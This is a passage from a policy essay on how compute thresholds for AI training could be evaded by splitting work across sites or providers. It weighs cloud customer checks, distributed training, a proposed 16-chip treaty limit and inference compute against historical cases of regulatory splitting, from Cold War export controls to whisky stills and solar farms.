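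Proving why the developer divided the work would be difficult, because developers also divide work for innocent reasons, such as the power shortages described earlier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts by 2025, and that OpenAI and Google had already used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Prosecutors would probably need internal messages or false customer names to show that a developer had divided the work to avoid reporting it.

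A compute rule could instead follow Britain's VAT rules, which do not require proof of intent, and count connected workloads as one without accusing anyone of an offence. That would be fairer to a developer who used several sites because of power shortages, but regulators would still need to find the connections.

Cloud companies are the obvious source of that information. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that these companies follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks. A cloud company would check who owns and runs a customer's business and what the customer plans to do with the chips. It would also add up the customer's chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold. It would not have to read the customer's data or code.

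A 10²⁵ FLOP training run takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. If cloud companies issued a warning at half that amount, 3.5 million, a customer could avoid it by dividing the work equally among three companies and using about 2.3 million at each. The companies could see the full 7 million if they combined their records.

Combining records would mean sharing commercially sensitive information about customers, most of whom have done nothing suspicious. It would also miss a customer who used three names, unless someone traced the owners. The FCC had DISH's contracts and still needed years of litigation to establish control. A cloud company would have to make a similar judgement quickly and with much less evidence.

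Technical signals could help. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses, but says this will probably be difficult unless cloud companies share information. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the tests involved cooperative users, accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. None of these checks covers a developer that owns its chips.

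### Training with less communication

Developers have concentrated training because the machines must keep combining their results. Newer methods let each site work on its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, this often reduces the need for synchronisation by a factor of up to 500.

In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, machines on a gigabit line spent 0.6 percent of their time calculating. If they exchanged results once every 500 steps, they would calculate for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and spend 76 percent of their time calculating.

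Even with this method, an ordinary internet connection is worse for training than a data-centre network. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse, and each site still needs enough memory and fast local links to train a whole copy. By 2025, start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, but those models did worse on standard tests than others of similar size. The developers were mainly trying to show that the method worked, so it is unclear how much of the gap will remain.

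Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates many sites, and decentralised training, in which volunteers or companies contribute chips without a central coordinator. A regulator can hold the coordinator of a distributed run responsible, but in a decentralised run there may be nobody to notify the government or stop the training. No project had become fully decentralised when they wrote.

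Volunteers supplied Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, with about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. That number is weak evidence about AI training, because the two kinds of work need very different things from the hardware. Training methods that require less communication between machines do not reduce the total compute a model needs, and the largest companies can adopt the same methods. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect those companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain relevant. The more immediate risk is to rules that exempt small clusters. *The Closing Window* calls distributed training one of the main ways someone could use unmonitored clusters to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

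### A treaty limit of 16 chips

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under that agreement, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into monitored data centres. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 50 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The American export rule of November 2026 starts at about 760 H100s, nearly fifty times as many.

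Such a low limit would make splitting much harder, since a developer would need a great many sites. Governments would also have to find small clusters in universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. Registration would be less burdensome than moving the chips, but officials would still have to check that owners had registered and track sales.

Barnett suggests limiting memory as a possible first response to distributed training. Storing the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 200 gigabytes, and training it takes several times more. A small site without enough memory could not train its own copy, however fast its chips were. But running finished models also takes memory, so a strict limit would affect many harmless users.

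If a memory limit were not enough, governments could lower the size limit further or ask internet providers to look for data traffic that suggested sites were training together. Barnett concedes that competent adversaries might defeat such monitoring. The monitoring would also cover the traffic of many people who had nothing to do with AI.

Tracking chips from the factory would be easier than finding them later, because few factories make advanced ones. It would not help with chips that had already been sold or smuggled. Governments might also hide some of their own chips in military data centres or in stockpiles built up before the agreement.

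Inspectors could look for large sites by their power use and heat. Small sites are less conspicuous. For example, Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about as much as fifty of the Bitcoin machines described earlier. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from weather modelling or other scientific computing, and there are no published estimates of how often it would raise a false alarm.

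Chips could instead count their own operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but they are meant for finding faults and would be easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If governments did not trust the meters, they could require operators to show inspectors all their work or, as a last resort, switch the chips off. Switching them off would remove the economic benefits of AI along with the risks.

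Whistleblowing does not require new hardware. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must report each year on warnings from AI companies' employees. Barnett also proposes regular interviews with researchers under a treaty, and argues that a secret state programme would be hard to staff unnoticed because relatively few people can advance the most capable models. Whistleblowing and interviews would be less useful against a small group that used published methods, or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

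The strongest objection to the 16-chip limit is that it might not stay effective for long. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In 100 days, 16 H100s could perform about 5.5 × 10²² operations. After about five years at the slowest rate, or little more than one year at the fastest, a developer could use that small cluster to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, and would not have to split anything to stay under the limit.

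The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and distributed methods. This is its most intrusive part, since it would limit what scientists could study and publish, and other countries would want proof that nobody was doing such research in secret. Some governments might refuse to join for that reason alone, or because they did not want foreign inspectors at military sites. Barnett accepts that many of these measures are unnecessary for governments that want only safety reports or legal liability. They make sense mainly for a government that thinks a single forbidden training run could be catastrophic.

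### Compute used after training

A threshold on training also doesn't account for later improvements. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by using more compute when they run it (inference), for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which, with extra inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁶. The model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

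The Commission counts the inference a developer uses to generate private training data towards the EU threshold, so the paper's claim that the threshold doesn't address inference is true only of inference for users. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, which may reflect compute used after training. The gap in Europe is therefore smaller than one would expect from the 10²⁵ figure, provided officials find out what the model can do.

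Cluster limits are also less useful once a model has been trained. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte. Anyone with a copy and a small cluster could run the model, so a limit on unmonitored clusters would have to be very low to prevent this. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model would be far easier than controlling its use afterwards.

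Cloud companies could extend their customer checks to inference, but they would have to monitor huge numbers of short requests rather than a few long training jobs. Those requests can contain private conversations and business secrets. Ansari found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of 20 proposed ways to govern inference, but none was adequate against a capable government running its own models. The proposals work best with companies that cooperate, and do little to control a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own chips.

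## What decided whether splitting worked

Most computing thresholds are too new for anyone to know how well they withstand splitting, but the older rules have been in force long enough to judge.

| Case | What the rule counted | Whom it regulated | Main response | Aggregation rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's simplified sales tax | Yearly sales | Companies | New companies | Tests of finance, shareholding and activity | Splitting worked |
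| Supercomputer exports | MTOPS per machine | Exporters | Upgrades and clusters | Processors that shared memory or special links | Clusters passed the limit by 2000 |
| Cellular licences | Licences per market | Telephone companies | Fleet Call pooled dispatch channels | None | Worked, with the FCC's consent |
| Spectrum discounts | Bidders' revenue | Bidders | DISH financed two small bidders | Revenue of anyone with de facto control | Failed |
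| Lowland stills | Volume of the still | Distillers | Faster stills | Not needed, as the charge was per gallon | Worked until Parliament changed the tax |
| Highland stills | Minimum still size | Distillers | Small unlicensed stills | None | Common until the reforms of 1822 and 1823 |
| Indian reserved products | Value of machinery | Manufacturers | Staying small | All factories in one undertaking | Growth suffered; amount of splitting unknown |
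| English solar farms | Megawatts | Developers | Farms of 49.9 MW | Not relevant to single small farms | Ministers raised the threshold |
| American wind and solar | Megawatts per site | Producers | Gaps of just over a mile | Affiliated projects within one mile, later up to ten | Worked until 2020, harder since |
| German biogas | Kilowatts per plant | Plant owners | Several small plants together | Neighbouring plants, whoever owned them | Worked until 2009, little gain since |
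| American air permits | Tons of pollution a year | Site owners | xAI's turbines on trailers | Units with the same industry, controller and site | Undecided; a judge rejected the exemption |
| Chinese Bitcoin ban | Nothing (total ban) | Miners | Hidden sites, moves abroad | Not needed | Large sites closed, but mining continued |
| AI chip exports | Speed and links, later density, of each chip | Exporters | Redesign, smuggling, renting | Linked data centres, since November 2026 | Scarcity, with large leaks |
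| EU model rules | Total training FLOP | Developers | Not yet clear | All compute used for one model, with exceptions | Too early to judge |

In some of these cases, owners hardly split anything. Lowland distillers sped up their stills, for example, and English solar developers built smaller farms. The other cases are a better test of why splitting works.

Whether splitting worked may have depended on four terms in the earlier inequality, S + J + pF < C: the efficiency lost by splitting (S), the cost of joining the pieces (J), the chance that a regulator sees who controls them (p) and the gain from avoiding the rule (C). It may also have depended on how much the unit below the threshold kept improving, which changes S and J over time.

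### Lost efficiency

Clusters of ordinary computers fit this explanation best. The export limit worked while no group of small machines could match a supercomputer. Once a cluster became the cheaper way to get the same speed, the limit no longer held back buyers who could run one.

China's use of weaker AI chips is the worst fit for the idea that lost efficiency deters splitting. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes an expert's estimate that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That ratio seems high, because the H800's main handicap was its slower links between chips. Chinese companies still ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024. A buyer who cannot legally get the better chip has to choose between an inefficient substitute and nothing. Lost efficiency is therefore a much stronger deterrent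 when the owner could get a licence for the large unit.

### Joining the pieces

Bitcoin mining fits this explanation best. Miners who split up their operations have almost nothing to join back together, and China still had about an eighth of the world's mining capacity five years after it banned mining entirely.

The link between the pieces also mattered. Wind farms sell their power through the public grid, and cluster builders used network equipment that anyone could buy. In both cases, others had already built or designed the link for ordinary customers, so using it attracted no attention. Contracts linked DISH to its two small bidders, who had to file them with the FCC, and those contracts became the evidence against them.

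German biogas is the worst fit for the idea that splitting works when the pieces are easy to link. The grid connected neighbouring plants as easily after 2009 as before, but splitting stopped paying because the law now counted those plants as one. Easy links make splitting practical, but an owner gains nothing from it if the regulator adds the pieces up.

### A better unit below the threshold

Supercomputer controls are the clearest example of a rule undermined by improvements in ordinary products. Officials had to repeatedly raise the limit so that it stayed above the performance of common business computers.

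The same machines also displaced Soviet supercomputers. Wolcott (1993), in *Soviet Advanced Technology*, reports that buyers in the former Soviet Union with hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend were attracted to Western workstations and mid-range computers, which were reliable, could stand beside an engineer's desk, and could be imported with few restrictions. The largest Western machines remained under tight control.

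American wind farms least fit the idea that splitting depends on units becoming more powerful. Developers got around the one-mile rule for years with 80-MW projects, even though the capacity of each project stayed the same. Owners don't need better units if they can have as many as necessary. Improvement therefore has more to do with how long a threshold lasts than with whether owners can split to avoid it.

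### Seeing who is in control

DISH fits best because the FCC had its contracts. Regulators rarely have such good evidence. Lind and Mastanduno cite a study in which American officials said that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in "mere days". Uncovering its illegal activity can take years, or may never happen.

Clusters are the worst fit for an explanation based on who controlled the parts. The export rules did not count machines on an ordinary network together, even when they obviously had the same owner. The German biogas rule did not depend on control either, but it worked against splitting because it counted neighbouring plants together, whoever owned them.

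### The size of the gain

This explanation fits Highland whisky best. Small stills were as easy to hide in 1825 as in 1820, but many more distillers took out licences after Parliament cut the duty. Heavier fines also helped.

A large gain leads people to try splitting but does little to help them succeed. The clearest example is DISH, whose partners failed with billions of dollars at stake, while Japanese business groups split successfully for modest tax savings.

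In these cases, splitting clearly failed or stopped being worthwhile only where regulators added the pieces together using facts they could check. A good aggregation rule is therefore the best single predictor of the outcome. Japan also had an aggregation rule, but companies could easily arrange the facts it relied on. There are too few cases to measure how much each of the five explanations mattered, and several often change at once. Mass-produced chips, for instance, made small computers both faster and cheaper to combine.

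### Did the Cold War controls fail?

The supercomputer controls failed by the standard in the table, since buyers could exceed the limit with clusters. Lind and Mastanduno judge CoCom, the wider Western control system, almost as harshly, arguing that it grew too broad, leaked and set allies against one another.

In 1976 a Pentagon report urged officials to control manufacturing know-how rather than finished products. Know-how has both civilian and military uses, so the controls expanded. Meanwhile, members of CoCom, the US-led export-control group, requested exceptions for thousands of sales a year. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The company had earlier refused, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

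Lind and Mastanduno also quote a CIA official who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. That figure reflects spying as much as trade. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a report by the US National Academies, points out that export controls are not designed to stop espionage. A fair test of CoCom would therefore exclude losses to spies, such as the advanced radar that an earlier National Academies report gave as an example of a major loss.

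Despite these leaks, the Soviet Union stayed far behind in computing. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology Little Prospect for Catching Up* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more for internal memory and over ten for high-performance magnetic storage. Wolcott estimates that the high-performance computers Soviet-bloc factories mass-produced for Soviet users added at most about 1.2 billion operations a second of capacity in any year from 1980 to 1992. The American company Cray Research alone reached tens of billions a year.

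Much of the lag had domestic causes. The CIA blamed rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, and managers who put production quotas ahead of quality. It cited a factory in Yerevan that the Soviet Union had bought complete from Japan, with a capacity of 120 million bits of computer memory a year. In its first eighteen months, the factory made fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5 percent of capacity. The Japanese equipment worked, but the quality of Soviet metals was too poor.

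Soviet leaders had also chosen to keep their distance from Western computing. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, estimates that Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their main M-20 and M-220 computers in about fifteen years. IBM built more than 14,000 of one series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman, who later led the Stanford studies of supercomputer controls, thought the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them.

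Western computers that reached the Soviet Union did not necessarily go where they were most useful. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Soviet agencies often outbid one another. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found that Soviet industry learned little from imported technology and that imports sometimes weakened its ability to innovate.

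Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, go further, reporting that even studies designed to measure the effect of controls found no substantial evidence of one, and that the gap between Soviet and Western computing did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the relaxation was only partial and Western computing kept advancing, so Soviet engineers could have benefited from better access and still not caught up.

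Some evidence suggests that access mattered. Wolcott found that the security policies of both East and West had forced Soviet designers to rely on weak domestic suppliers, so one late component could hold up an entire machine. The CIA thought a complete foreign factory or detailed know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while. Lind and Mastanduno cite a Pentagon calculation that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. If that is right, stopping more of these acquisitions would have preserved some of the lead, but the Pentagon wanted tighter controls and so had reason to stress the damage.

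*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) provides more independent evidence from East Germany. It estimates that without industrial espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. A few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the benefit. The estimate covers industry in general rather than computing, and it measures the value of what got through rather than what the controls stopped. Still, it is evidence that communist industry could make some use of Western technology.

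Domestic failings probably explain most of the Soviet lag, and export controls probably added to it in particular fields. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls "likely mattered". They worry more that Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones at using and improving what they obtain, so controls on China cannot depend on the same domestic weaknesses.

### Denial, delay, cost and information

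Galeev and Sastry say of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but later call its results mixed. Lind and Mastanduno agree with them on most of the facts, including the leaks. Whether those facts amount to failure depends on what the controls were meant to achieve.

If CoCom's aim was to keep the other side from ever getting the technology, it often failed, including where denial mattered most. The CIA judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority projects and that the shortages affected everyone else. Wolcott likewise accepted that Soviet computing power may have been enough for selected uses such as nuclear weapons design. A government that can get only a few machines will give them to its most important projects, so a small leak can defeat a control on weapons even while the rest of the economy lacks computers.

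CoCom did better at delay. In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The value of a delay depends on how fast the technology improves. If computers double in speed every two years, a country three years behind has machines about a third as fast as the best, and one ten years behind has machines about one thirty-second as fast. If progress stops, the country behind eventually catches up, even after a long delay.

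Controls can also raise the other side's costs. The National Academies found that the Soviet Union could make some of the Western technology it needed only at "inordinate expense". Similarly, a Chinese company that needs more H800 chips to do the same work has to spend more, but it can still get the chips. The countries that impose controls also lose business. Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005, because restrictions encouraged foreign manufacturers to avoid American parts.

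Better information is a more modest aim, and it can conflict with denying access. American officials learned from licence applications which computers the Russian nuclear laboratories wanted, but after the government blocked those sales, the laboratories bought machines without telling American officials. If officials had mainly wanted to know what the laboratories owned, they might have done better to approve a slower machine and monitor it. Splitting is especially damaging to this aim because the government learns nothing about a large project divided into unreported pieces, even if the division makes the project much less efficient.

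### Evasion that nobody recorded

These cases are a biased sample because most of them are known for how people got around the rules. Trials, audits and newspaper investigations document evasion, but a company that drops its plans because of a rule usually leaves no record.

Suppose 100 owners consider splitting. The rule deters 60 of them, 30 split undetected, and inspectors catch the other 10. A historian who works from court records will find the 10 who were caught but no sign of the 60 who were deterred, and may conclude that the rule failed. The historian will also miss the 30 undetected evaders, who are three-quarters of all those who split. Relying on court records can therefore make a rule look either worse or better than it was.

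The National Academies panel examined classified intelligence and still found that neither intelligence agencies nor licensing officials knew precisely how often companies made illegal sales. Much of what the West knew about Soviet methods came from one KGB officer, code-named Farewell, who passed on detailed information in 1981. Ten years later, no comparable source was available to the public.

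Studies that count everyone are more reliable. Counts of English solar farms and surveys of Indian factories, for example, revealed owners who had stayed small because of a rule, which no court would have recorded. Nobody has a similar count of everyone who considered buying a supercomputer between 1984 and 2006, so how much those controls deterred buyers is still largely unknown.

The older cases also tend to involve harms that add up gradually. Scotland's illicit stills cost the government revenue, but it continued to collect duty on licensed whisky. A rule meant to prevent a single catastrophe has much less room for error. If 50 developers each have a 2 percent chance of secretly completing a forbidden training run, and the chances are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). To bring that down to about 5 percent, the regulator would have to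 reduce each developer's chance to 0.1 percent.

Not every forbidden run would end in catastrophe, and governments would presumably spend more to prevent one than they did to collect whisky duty. The supercomputer controls are the closest precedent, since officials wrote them partly with nuclear weapons in mind. But Russia and China already had nuclear weapons when their laboratories obtained American machines, so the machines could improve an existing arsenal but not create a new nuclear power.
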